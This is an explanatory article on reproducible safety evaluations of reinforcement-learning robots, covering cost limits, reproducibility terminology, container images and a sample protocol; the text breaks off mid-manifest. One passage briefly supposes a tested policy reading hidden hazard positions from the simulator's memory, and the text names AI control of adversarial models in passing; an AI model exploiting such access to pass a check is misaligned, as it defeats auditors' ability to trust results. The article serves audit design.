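# Reproducible safety evaluations: containerised experimental protocols and their use in AI audits

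## Reproducibility, containers and AI assurance: the basic concepts

A safety evaluation of an AI system is an experiment in which someone runs the system under chosen conditions and records how often it does harm or comes close to it. Reproducibility means that a second party can repeat the experiment with the same data, code, methods and evaluation conditions and obtain consistent results. This can be hard even with software, although anyone can copy a program exactly. According to the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a number of systematic efforts to recompute published results in various fields failed in more than half of the attempts, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and workflow.

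A containerised experimental protocol supplies that detail in a form a computer can run. It packages an experiment's software as a container image, a fixed set of files from which another machine can start the same program, and adds the instructions, settings and scoring rules that the files do not specify. These protocols suit tests of systems that act step by step, such as a simulated robot, a vehicle, or a language model that uses tools inside a prepared computer environment (an agent evaluation). "Control" here means steering such a system, although AI safety researchers also use the word for methods of containing a model that may be working against its overseers.

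### A robot that never hit a hazard

Suppose a developer trains a simulated robot to drive to a target and reports that it never hit a hazard in 200 test runs. An auditor wants to know whether to believe this.

This is the Goal task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of robot exercises, and from a successor that Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In the version that *Safe CoR* (2024) uses, the robot must reach a randomly placed goal without entering any of eight hazard areas. At every step, its sensors give a coarse reading of where the goal and the hazards lie, and its policy turns that reading into a movement. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses a system's next action from what the system observes.

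Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. The simulator issues a reward, a number that measures success at the task, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In the experiments of *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), the robot received a steady reward for moving towards the goal and a large one for reaching it. The simulator counts hazards separately. Entering one does not necessarily slow the robot, but it adds to a second number, the safety cost.

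An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from starting state to end. The simulator places the hazards at new random positions for each episode, often across the path to the goal, so the developer's 200 episodes have 200 different hazard layouts. Training also involves chance. The training seed is the number that starts the random number generator for one training run, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce different policies. The developer's statement about "the robot" therefore describes one policy from one seed, unless the developer says otherwise.

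The developer claims a violation rate of zero. The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the system breaks a stated safety limit. Researchers in this field usually limit the average cost instead. They look for the policy π that maximises expected reward R(π), subject to expected cost C(π) ≤ b, where b is a limit fixed in advance. A policy can meet that limit and still have a high violation rate. Ji and colleagues, for example, used a limit of 25 per episode when they compared algorithms. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20, which meets the limit, but its violation rate is 10% if any cost counts as a violation. A policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode also meets the limit, with a violation rate of 100%. In Ji and colleagues' results for the Goal task, one algorithm counts as compliant with an average cost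 of 0.91 times the limit, or about 23 per episode, so "compliant" there does not mean that the system never hit a hazard.

*Safe CoR* sets the limit at 0.025 for its Goal task, a thousand times lower than 25. The two limits may well be equally strict, since 25 spread over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone.

### What the auditor might check

The least demanding check is to repeat the run on the same machine with the same files and seeds. If the number of violations differs, either something in the set-up varies that nobody recorded, or the developer misreported the result. More demanding checks are pointless until someone explains the difference.

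To reproduce the result, the auditor takes the developer's materials to another machine. The National Academies hold that in many cases the numbers should then match to the last bit. For some questions, the results need only fall within an accepted range of variation, and for complex systems such as deep learning, researchers are still working out how wide that range should be. The auditor also has to decide what to reproduce. She can load the trained policy and run the 200 test episodes again, which tests the claim about this robot. Or she can train new policies from scratch, which tests the broader claim that the training method yields robots that avoid hazards. That broader claim may be false even if this robot does avoid them.

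Neither check will catch a mistake in the code that the developer hands over. Suppose the scoring program tests whether the centre of the robot lies inside a hazard and ignores its edges. The robot could clip hazards repeatedly and the program would still report zero violations, whichever machine it ran on. The National Academies note that rerunning code that contains an undetected error may give the same wrong result. To catch such an error, the auditor has to replicate, that is, test the same claim with independently written code or new data.

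Replicating a result with different code can give quite different answers. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of Constrained Policy Optimization, an established algorithm for training under a cost limit. On the Goal task with the simplest robot, the average cost was 1.10 times the limit with their own code, and 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit with two other code bases. The comparison covers only 10 evaluation rounds over 3 seeds, so chance may explain part of the gap. An auditor who reran only one of the three implementations would not have seen the gap at all.

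The remaining question is validity, which is whether the test measures what people want to know when they ask if the robot is safe. In the same set of results, two of the safety-minded algorithms recorded an average cost of 0.00 on the Goal task with a four-legged robot. Their reward was also 0.00, on a scale where an ordinary algorithm with no safety constraint scores 1. A robot can get both scores by hardly moving, so the statement that it never hit a hazard would be true and reproducible but would not show that it can do the task safely.

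Validity also depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world. Ji and colleagues concede that their results may transfer only in part to real safety-critical applications, and that their constraints omit considerations specific to people working alongside machines. Rerunning the simulation cannot address either limitation.

### Words that have changed places

Publications use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted several dozen of them by usage. Some make no distinction between the two words. Most of the others follow a convention that goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group wrote of "reproducible research" in 1992. In this convention, reproducing means running the original code on the original data, and replicating means reaching the same finding with new data. A third group swaps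 the two meanings. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 machine learning workshop paper, which offered little justification for it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose conferences award badges to papers with checked code, adopted the swapped usage in 2016. It cited the international vocabulary of measurement, which defines repeatability as the spread of readings when everything stays the same and reproducibility as the spread when the operator, instrument or place changes. Barba finds this unconvincing because that vocabulary does not define replicability. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) exchanged the definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match the rest of science. ACM did not change papers that already had badges, so "replicated" on an old paper can mean what "reproduced" means on a new one.

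| What happens | ACM, to May 2020 | ACM, since then | National Academies | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, same set-up | repeatability | repeatability | reproducibility | repetition |
| Different team, original code and materials | replicability | reproducibility | reproducibility | reproduction |
| Different team, independent code and materials | reproducibility | replicability | replicability, if the study obtains its own data | replication |

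ACM's definitions need two refinements for control tasks. First, ACM begins by distinguishing between teams. For an audit, it is more useful to distinguish between machines, so an auditor who uses the developer's computer is repeating the run. Second, a simulated robot has no fixed dataset, because each new seed generates new episodes. Running the developer's code with fresh seeds therefore counts here as reproduction. Replication starts when someone else writes the code, or brings in tasks or data from outside the protocol. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses "reproducibility" in much the same sense as the last column.

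### What a container is

A container is an isolated process that a computer starts from a container image. Docker is the best-known container tool, and its *What is an image?* defines an image as a standardised package of all the files, binaries, libraries and configuration that the container needs. Users cannot modify an existing image, but they can make a new one or add changes on top of it.

Each addition is a layer, which records the files added, changed or removed. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives an example with five layers that roughly fits the robot. The bottom layer holds basic system commands and a tool for installing packages. The second adds the Python programming language, and the third adds a text file listing the libraries the program needs. The fourth contains those libraries, here the physics simulator and the neural network software, and the fifth contains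 the developer's own code. When someone starts a container, Docker adds a writable layer on top, as Copes explains in *Introduction to Docker Images*. The program's changes go into that layer and the image stays the same, so two people can start from an identical state. The experimenter therefore has to save logs and results outside the container, or she will lose them when she deletes it.

People usually identify container images by tags, short labels such as "robot-test:latest", but the owner of a tag can later point it at a different image. A digest is more reliable because it is a cryptographic hash, a long number computed from the image's content, and in practice changing even one byte produces a different digest. An auditor who records the digest can later establish which image she ran, although the digest does not indicate the image's quality.

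A virtual machine includes a full guest operating system along with the application, as Microsoft's *What is Docker?* explains. A container normally shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that allocates memory, processor time and access to devices. This makes containers lighter than virtual machines, but it also means that part of the experiment's environment is always outside the container image. The host provides the kernel, processor, graphics card and graphics driver, and any of these can alter a result.

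A list of dependencies is weaker still. It names the libraries a program needs, ideally with version numbers, but leaves the next user to find and install them. Safety Gym, for example, relied on a library called mujoco-py to connect to its physics simulator. Ji and colleagues report that mujoco-py required particular versions of a compiler and that its maintainers stopped updating it after 2021. A user who has only the library's name must reassemble a working set of old software around it, whereas an image from the time already contains both the library and the compiler. An image can also be moved from development lab to test lab to production without modification, according to NIST (2017), the US standards institute.

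### Why an image is not yet a protocol

An auditor who has only the container image for the robot test cannot check the developer's claim. She does not know which command starts the test, how many episodes to run or which seeds to use. The image may include the scoring code, but not the reason for its threshold or the rule for handling an episode in which the simulator crashed. She also does not know which graphics card the developer used, or how far her count can be from zero before it contradicts the claim.

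A containerised protocol therefore consists of the image together with the written instructions, settings, seeds, scoring rules and host requirements needed to rerun the experiment. The idea is older than containers. From about 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students at Stanford to leave their work so that a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command. Two other Stanford researchers, Buckheit and Donoho, argued in a passage quoted by Barba that the real scholarship in a computational paper is the complete software environment and the complete set of instructions that produced the figures. Containers made it much easier to provide the environment, but researchers still have to write down the instructions.

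The National Academies recommend that researchers provide the input data, the method with its steps and parameters, preferably in executable form, and details of the operating system, hardware and libraries. A container image includes the libraries and can hold the data and code, but someone has to record the rest. Computer systems conferences also use a tolerance for differences in results. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers try to obtain a paper's main results on the same or a comparable set-up "within the allowed tolerance". A protocol should specify this tolerance in advance so that the two sides don't have to argue about it after seeing the results.

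### Assurance, audit and the place of a rerun

AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system meets stated safety claims, so that others can justifiably rely on them. One way to check the evidence is an audit, in which someone independent of the developer examines it against criteria fixed beforehand. The evidence package is everything the auditor receives for one claim, namely the protocol, the container images, the model or some form of access to it, the logs and the reported results.

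Developers can make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The main claim might be that the robot is safe enough to work among staff in a warehouse. That claim depends on several others. The eight hazards in the simulator must represent the dangers of the warehouse. The simulated robot must move like the physical one, and the policy in the physical robot must be the one the developer tested. The test must have produced zero violations in 200 episodes, and that result must be good enough given how many hours the robot will work and what a collision would do to a person.

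A rerun gives direct evidence about the last of these claims. If the protocol records a digest of the trained policy, the auditor can also check whether it matches the policy in the warehouse robot. She needs other evidence for the remaining claims, including trials with the physical machine, an engineer's analysis of possible failures, incident records, and a review of the scoring code by someone who did not write it. ACM took a similarly modest view of reruns when it began awarding badges. Version 1.0 of its *Artifact Review and Badging* called a rerun with the authors' own materials a weak form of reproducibility and an important first step.

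If an auditor's rerun agrees with the developer's report, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because most of the safety case remains to be examined. A rerun that disagrees can be strong evidence that the system is unsafe. If the auditor follows the protocol exactly and counts nine collisions in 200 episodes, for example, the developer has to explain them before anyone spends money on warehouse trials.

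## Why reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce

An auditor who retrains a robot with the developer's own code may get one that behaves quite differently, even if nobody has made a mistake or misreported anything. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers worked out why in a handful of studies that repeatedly trained the same systems, changing one thing at a time. They measured reward and paid little attention to safety, but every problem they found also affects safety tests, which have some additional problems.

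### A learner that produces its own data

An image classifier learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures, so two training runs use the same pictures, even if the order differs. Two runs of reinforcement learning on a robot can learn from different data, because the policy chooses the robot's movements and so affects what the robot encounters. The training algorithm then uses those encounters to change the policy.

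Suppose two runs on the Goal task are identical for the first 5,000 steps. Then a tiny rounding difference sends one robot to the left of a hazard and the other to the right. The first finds open floor and reaches the goal, while the second drives into more hazards. The next update changes the two policies differently, so from then on the robots visit different places and learn from different experiences. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect. Training language models by reinforcement learning creates the same feedback loop, because the model learns from answers it writes, but the early studies used video games and robots.

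Nagarajan and his co-authors measured the effect on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action and the policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They first removed every source of chance they could find. Random numbers determine the network's starting weights, the exploratory moves during training and the past experiences used in each update, so they gave each of these its own seeded generator. They also set the graphics card to repeat its calculations exactly. Five training runs then produced identical learning curves and the same final score, 146.7.

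Next they reintroduced the sources of randomness one at a time, with five runs of 20 million steps for each source. They scored every final network on 100 episodes.

| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of past experiences | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Graphics card arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
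| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Random behaviour of the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The graphics card is the most surprising entry, because all five of those runs used the same algorithm and the same random numbers. They stayed alike for tens of thousands of steps, until rounding differences grew large enough to change an action. The order of the rows is less reliable. Five runs per row were too few to establish that starting weights matter more than exploratory moves, and the 7% for past experiences becomes 21% when each run is scored by its best network instead of its last. The scores in the row for random game behaviour are low because those runs used a harder version of the game, which repeats the player's previous move a quarter of the time.

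The score of 146.7 is also higher than the mean of every other group. If a developer fixed all her seeds and reported that score, the result would be repeatable but flattering. Fixing the seeds lets an auditor check that the developer ran what she says she ran, but it doesn't show what a training run with different seeds would produce.

Fixing the seeds also did not reproduce the results on a different machine. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran the deterministic program on a second computer, its learning curve matched the first computer's at the start and then diverged, although each computer repeated its own curve exactly. The two machines had different graphics cards, operating systems and library versions, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the divergence. The paper recommends Docker containers, among other tools, for packaging such conditions with the code. A container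 would have kept the library versions the same, but the graphics cards would still have differed.

### Ten runs of one program

A year earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had made the field take notice. Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained simulated figures to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their tasks included HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has a single leg and falls over easily. For HalfCheetah, they ran Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard training algorithm, ten times with the same settings but a different seed each time. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

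Two groups of five runs came from the same process, but their average curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which means that a gap at least this large should arise about once in 600 comparisons between groups from the same process. If a paper had presented the two curves under different names, readers would have concluded that one method beats the other. But ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one division shows only that such a gap can occur, not how often.

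Five runs was normal at the time, or even generous. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's group reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had the group itself. They then work out how many seeds a comparison needs. Some of the reviewed papers had also reported only the best few of several runs.

Results depend on the implementation as well as the random seed. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the original code reached an average reward of 1,939, a second code base 834 and a third, from OpenAI, 205. On Hopper, the OpenAI code scored highest with 2,828, followed by the original with 2,674 and the second code base with 1,303. Because the ranking changed between tasks, these results don't show that one implementation is simply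 faulty. Three implementations of another algorithm, DDPG, scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah. These figures are averages over five runs with standard errors of up to about 600, but the largest gaps are well beyond that.

Changes in settings had effects of the same size. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a later refinement of TRPO, scored 2,790 on Hopper with a policy network of two layers of 64 units, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, a size also common in the literature. Researchers tune such settings, called hyperparameters, by trying several values and keeping the best. If they tune their own method carefully and leave the rival method on its default settings, they can make almost anything look like progress.

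Which algorithm performs better also depends on the task. DDPG scored roughly four times as high as TRPO on HalfCheetah, but TRPO scored nearly twice as high as DDPG on Hopper. On a third task, Swimmer, a reward of about 130 suggested successful learning, but video showed the figure curled up and flailing. The paper therefore recommends showing the policy in action as well as reporting its score. Its most important recommendation is to report all hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods, and to publish the code.

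### What an algorithm's name leaves out

*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) notes that *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* did not establish which lines of code made the implementations differ. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) answered much of that question by examining PPO's components individually.

TRPO and PPO both improve a policy in small steps, because experience gathered by the current policy is a poor guide to what a very different policy would encounter. TRPO puts an explicit limit on how far the action probabilities may move in one update. PPO tries to get the same result more cheaply. For an action a taken in situation s, let ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), the factor by which the update changes that action's probability, and let A be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's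 average behaviour. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Once a good action has become 1 + ε times as likely, the formula gives no further credit for making it likelier still. The paper that introduced PPO presented this clipping as the reason for its success.

The standard PPO program makes nine additions to the algorithm that the PPO paper barely describes or omits. For instance, it divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales the sensor readings, cuts off extreme values and, on some tasks, lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom's team trained PPO and another algorithm, TRPO, with and without such additions, using at least 80 trained policies for each estimate. On Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, PPO scored 3,292 with the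 additions and 2,735 without them, while TRPO scored 3,050 with them and 2,791 without. The additions raised PPO's score by 557 points, whereas switching from TRPO to PPO, with the additions in both, raised the score by only 242.

On Humanoid, a more complicated figure, the older TRPO scored 1,030 with the extras, while PPO scored only 806. The comparison is a little unfair to PPO, because the researchers searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO and added one more of their own, but for PPO they used the combination in OpenAI's code.

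In the experiments, PPO's clipping consistently failed to keep the probability ratio ρ within the permitted range. Every update begins with ρ = 1, where clipping has no effect, so the first step can move ρ out of range, and after that the formula often provides no gradient to bring it back. A version of PPO without clipping, with retuned extras, scored 831 on Humanoid and 2,371 on Hopper, close to the standard version's 806 and 2,513, but it scored much lower than the standard version on Walker2d.

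Engstrom and colleagues suggest that differences of this kind may also explain the gaps between code bases in the 2017 study, which is plausible, though they did not test it. In an audit, a developer who states that she trained her robot with PPO has not yet specified a program, and an auditor who writes his own PPO from the published description will probably leave out something that matters.

Later work on safety algorithms, many of which build on PPO, found the same sensitivity. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of several such algorithms in *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks that runs on graphics cards. On a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target and avoids hazards, lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.1 was alone enough to raise the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the algorithm that had been beating them.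 The settings mostly affected reward. For three of the methods, the safety cost stayed close to its limit under most configurations, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on a developer's tuning.

### A real robot arm

With a physical robot, identical software and seeds may not produce the same run twice. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used Docker to manage the software for a UR5, an industrial arm that had to learn to reach points in a plane using two of its joints. As a first check, they trained the arm ten times with TRPO, using the same seed and settings each time. Seven runs agreed and the last three diverged. When they repeated the check in the manufacturer's simulator, which uses the same controller software, all ten learning curves stayed close together.

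The researchers suspect delayed sensor readings. If the computer can't process the network traffic from the arm fast enough, the readings arrive at slightly different moments in each run, and the cascading effect amplifies these differences. They never found out why the arm's controller lost its connection every four runs, so they restarted it after each run.

Lynnerup's group mainly wanted to check an earlier study by Mahmood and colleagues, who had tried 30 random sets of hyperparameters for each algorithm on the same robot arm. Mahmood's group could not release its experiment code for legal reasons, so Lynnerup's group worked from general library code and examples. It trained the arm ten times with each of the five best sets for TRPO and the five best for PPO, about 300 hours of robot time in total. For nine of the ten sets, the average score was below the published one. The best PPO set,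 for instance, had a published score of 176.6 but averaged 137.1 in the new runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 158.

Lynnerup and colleagues tested these differences statistically and found all nine significant. But they treated each published figure as an average over ten runs, when it was a single value, and single runs vary about three times as much as averages of ten. The confidence interval for the PPO set implies a standard deviation of about 33 between single runs, so 176.6 is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average, which is not unusual. However, nine out of ten differences go in the same direction, most likely because of selection. A set of hyperparameters gets into the top five of 30 partly by being good and partly by having had a lucky run, and that luck does not carry over when another laboratory repeats the experiment. Lynnerup's group did not dismiss the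 original work either, and concluded only that one run does not represent what a method can do.

The group acknowledged that it had not fixed the seeds for its main results and had left out one PPO run that failed for an unknown reason. In a safety evaluation, an unexplained failure may be the run the auditor most needs to see, although leaving it out is defensible when comparing algorithms by reward. The safety benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 make no further progress on this problem because they run entirely in simulation.

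### What safety adds

A safety result has two numbers that only make sense together. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, combine them in a useful way. They report the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no cost at all, or one minus the violation rate. They also report the "safe reward", for which they set the reward of every episode with a violation to zero before averaging:

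safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0],

where Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the reward and cost of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if the cost is zero and 0 otherwise.

On a hard version of the Goal task, an algorithm called CUP had an average reward of 7.2, the highest of the eleven methods. Only 15% of its episodes were free of violations, so its safe reward was 0.95. Another algorithm, C-TRPO, had no violations in 88% of its episodes, but its average reward was −2.5, which means the robot tended to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO, the paper's own method, had no violations in 68% of its episodes and a safe reward of 1.6. Safe reward is flawed when rewards are negative, because a violation then improves the score. For example, C-TRPO's safe reward is −2.2, slightly better than its average reward.

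SB-TRPO's average cost on this task was 18, which would meet the customary limit of 25 even though about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues reject that limit for this reason. They argue that no average number of violations is acceptable where any violation would be a catastrophe, and they set the limit to zero for all the methods they compare.

A cost limit of zero is reasonable for a robot that works near people, but it affects the comparison. Many of the older methods are Lagrangian, which means they multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The cost can never be below zero, so with a limit of zero the weight can never fall, and the outcome depends heavily on its starting value. These methods may therefore look worse at a limit of zero than at the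 limits they were designed for. Generous limits can be too easy to meet. In two of the eight easiest CRAX tasks, even ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the limit of 25, so meeting that limit in those tasks is not evidence that a safety algorithm handles safety well.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained one Lagrangian method under limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. When Wagner's group relaxed its own limit from 0 to 15, the rival methods became markedly less safe on the easier tasks and earned hardly any more reward. A developer who can set the limit after seeing the results can therefore pick a favourable one.

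Rare violations make results even harder to reproduce. A policy that violates a limit in one episode out of a hundred has about a 13% chance of completing 200 test episodes without a violation, so a clean record can be luck. Wagner's group attributes the imperfect safety of all the methods on the harder tasks partly to the rarity of the cost signal during training, which gives the algorithm few examples of what to avoid.

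Finally, CRAX measures violations during training separately from violations by the finished policy. It averages the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit over all of training, then divides by the limit. A score of 0 means the policy never exceeded the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by 100% on average. On one task, in which a humanoid figure must keep below a speed limit, the algorithm P3O scored more than 1. Three of the four methods compared on that task broke the limit at some point during training, though all four met it by the end. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they matter most when a developer trains a robot on a real warehouse floor or lets it keep learning there, and a table of final results doesn't include them.

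### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

The two recent papers are a fair sample of careful work, yet they differ on nearly everything an auditor would want to hold constant.

| | Wagner and colleagues (2025) | Tomilin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Safety-Gymnasium | CRAX |
| Training steps per run | 20 million | 500 million |
| Training seeds | 5 | 10 |
| Cost limit | 0 | 25 |
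| Episodes scored | last 50 during training | 128 with the final policy |
| Reported spread | standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
| Stated environment | Python 3.8, versioned task names | processor and graphics card models |

CRAX uses ten seeds, a number chosen after a trial with twenty, but its confidence intervals on the hardest tasks are still around 30% of the mean. The simulator's speed made ten seeds practical. CRAX estimates that the full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics card and would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Where a fast simulator exists, computing time is no longer a strong reason to run only three seeds.

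Wagner's group states that it cares about the policy a developer would deploy, not about safety during training. Yet it takes its scores from the last 50 training episodes, when the policy is still changing, so one score may mix several successive policies. The group also describes its standard deviations as variability across seeds, but for one method it reports an average cost of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 6.63. Five non-negative numbers that average 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2.2, so the figure must include some other variation, probably between episodes. This does not affect which algorithm is better, but it would matter a good deal to an auditor who used the published spread to decide whether her own result agrees.

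Software versions are the easiest thing to get right, and the omissions are small. *SB-TRPO* comes with code, exact commands and example seeds, which is more than most papers offered in 2017. Its instructions for a rerun give the Python version but refer the reader to Safety-Gymnasium's installation page without naming a release. Someone who follows them in a few years will install whatever version that page then recommends.

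Tasks with the same name can differ between studies. The 2017 study used version 1 of Hopper and the 2020 study used version 2, so their scores are not strictly comparable. CRAX has a Goal task based on the one in Safety-Gymnasium, with the same robot and the same aim, but makes it harder by adding goals and packing the hazards more densely, and warns that scores do not carry over. The physics engine CRAX uses also lacks some of the collision types in the original MuJoCo, so the two simulators may differ in what they count as a crash.

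### What a container does about each cause

A container deals well with causes of irreproducibility that lie in files, but it does little about chance and nothing about what a developer decides to leave out of her report. In the table, "removes" means that the cause can no longer make the auditor's rerun differ from the developer's run.

| Cause | Example | Effect of a container | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
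| Training seed | Two groups of five runs of the same program differed with p = 0.0016 | Only records it, if the files in the image include the seed | Other seeds still give other policies |
| Tuning | PPO scored 2,790 or 61 on Hopper, depending on the size of the network | Only records the final settings | Nobody can tell how many settings the developer tried, unless she logged them |
| Implementation | Three versions of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah | Removes it | The result may still depend on details of the shared code, including its errors |
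| Simulator version | Goal tasks in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium have different hazards | Removes it | The simulator may still be a poor model of the real robot |
| Hardware | Rounding on a graphics card gave a spread of 12%; a real arm diverged under a fixed seed | Leaves it untouched | The written protocol can record the host and any physical equipment |
| Selective reporting | Published scores came from the best 5 of 30 sets of hyperparameters | Leaves it untouched | The auditor needs a log of all runs, or a plan that the developer fixed beforehand |

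## How to package a control-safety experiment in a container

If a developer reports that her robot never hit a hazard in 200 test episodes, she can package the test so that an auditor can run it. The example below uses Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task and simplest robot, with a policy the developer has already trained. All file names, version numbers, hashes, seeds and thresholds are illustrative.

Some research groups already ask their own members for part of this. *Our Policy for Reproducibility & Transparency in Research*, a checklist from one machine learning group, requires every paper to come with the experiment's settings, its code, instructions for recreating the software environment, and the result data at a permanent web address. An auditor also needs a claim that the developer fixed beforehand, a way to check that she has the right files, and scoring code that she can replace with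 her own.

### The claim

The claim "the robot never hit a hazard" is imprecise, and the developer should specify what it means before she runs the test. She defines a violation as any episode in which the safety cost rises above zero, which is stricter than the usual limit on average cost. A robot that hardly moves would satisfy this claim, so she also requires it to reach the goal in at least 180 of the 200 episodes.

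She also needs a rule for episodes in which the software crashes. If she decides case by case afterwards, she may drop the episodes that matter, because a violent collision can make the physics calculation fail. Her protocol is to rerun a crashed episode once with the same seed and count it as a violation if it crashes again.

### Freezing the policy and the software

A training program usually saves the network many times, and only one of the saved files contains the policy that the claim is about. The developer records a hash of that file so that the auditor can check that she has the same one.

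The file must contain everything that turns sensor readings into movements. The standard PPO program, for example, rescales the readings using running averages, and a developer can easily save the network without those averages. The file's hash would still match, but the policy would receive readings on the wrong scale and drive badly. The developer also has to state whether the policy takes its most likely action or draws one at random, as it normally does during training.

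The task's name, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, includes a version number, but the physics engine and every other library have their own versions. The developer therefore writes a lock file that lists every library, including those that other libraries bring in, with an exact version and a hash of the download. Python's installer, pip, can then reject any file whose hash differs.

A build file, which Docker calls a Dockerfile, contains the commands that assemble an image. This one builds the image for the simulator:

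```dockerfile
FROM python:3.10-slim@sha256:5be4...
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
COPY requirements.lock /app/
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile \
    --require-hashes -r /app/requirements.lock
COPY simulator_server.py /app/
CMD ["python", "/app/simulator_server.py"]
```

The first line selects a base image that already contains Python and identifies it by digest. The second lets the developer set a fixed date for the timestamps in the image. The "RUN" command installs the libraries from the lock file and leaves out download caches and compiled copies, which tend to differ between builds. The last two lines add the developer's program and start it.

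After the build, the developer uploads the image to a registry (a server that stores images) and records the image's digest. Everyone who runs the test then downloads the image by that digest.

### Three containers and an interface

For an audit, separate containers for the policy, the simulator and the scorer are better than a single image, though a single image is easier to start. With separate containers, the policy receives only the sensor readings that the simulator sends it. If they shared a program, the policy might read the exact hazard positions from the simulator's memory, by mistake or by design. The auditor can also swap in her own scorer without changing anything else.

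The containers need a fixed interface, an agreed set of messages that they exchange. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) describes the interface DeepMind created for training environments built with Unity, a commercial game engine. A learning program connects to the simulator, which is already running in its container. The program sends a request to create a world with certain settings, then a request to join it, and receives a list of the available actions and sensor readings. It then sends one request per step, and each response contains the requested readings and whether the episode has ended.

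In the robot example, each request contains two numbers, one for driving and one for turning, and the response contains the sensor readings. The simulator logs the reward and the cost but does not send them to the policy.

Simulated time must stop while the simulator waits for an action. Unity normally runs in real time, and when a scene becomes too complex it lengthens the interval between frames. That suits a game, but in a safety test a slow computer would give the policy fewer chances to steer in each simulated second, and the robot might hit more hazards for that reason alone. DeepMind took control of the interval and set it to 33 milliseconds by default.

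Passing messages between containers slows the experiment, but not enough to matter here. On a workstation with two 18-core processors, one copy of a DeepMind environment produced 445 frames a second, drawing an image for each without using the graphics card. At that rate, 200 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about seven and a half minutes.

Containers let DeepMind's researchers change their learning programs without touching the environments. Ward and colleagues list four published studies that used environments packaged this way. They also expected containers to make results more robust, which is plausible but unmeasured, since they report no rerun on a second machine.

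### Seeds and starting states

The developer uses 200 consecutive seeds, 1000 to 1199, one per episode. This range is only weak evidence that the seeds weren't hand-picked, though it looks less suspicious than a scattered list. A policy that commits violations in 1% of episodes has about a 13% chance of completing 200 episodes without one, so a dishonest developer would find a range with no violations after seven or eight attempts on average. The auditor should therefore also run some seeds she chooses herself.

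A seed gives the same hazard layout only if the code that draws the random numbers stays the same, so the developer also saves the starting positions of the robot, the goal and all eight hazards in every episode. If a later version of the simulator places the hazards differently for seed 1000, the auditor will see the mismatch with the saved positions before the robot moves.

The developer collects all these choices in a manifest, a short file that both people and programs can read:

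```yaml
claim:
  statement: "The policy enters no hazard in 200 episodes"
  violation: "cost above 0 at any step"
  minimum_success: "goal reached in at least 180 episodes"
  crashed_episode: "repeat once, then count as a violation"
policy:
  file: policy.pt
  sha256: 9f2c41...
  action: most_likely
images:
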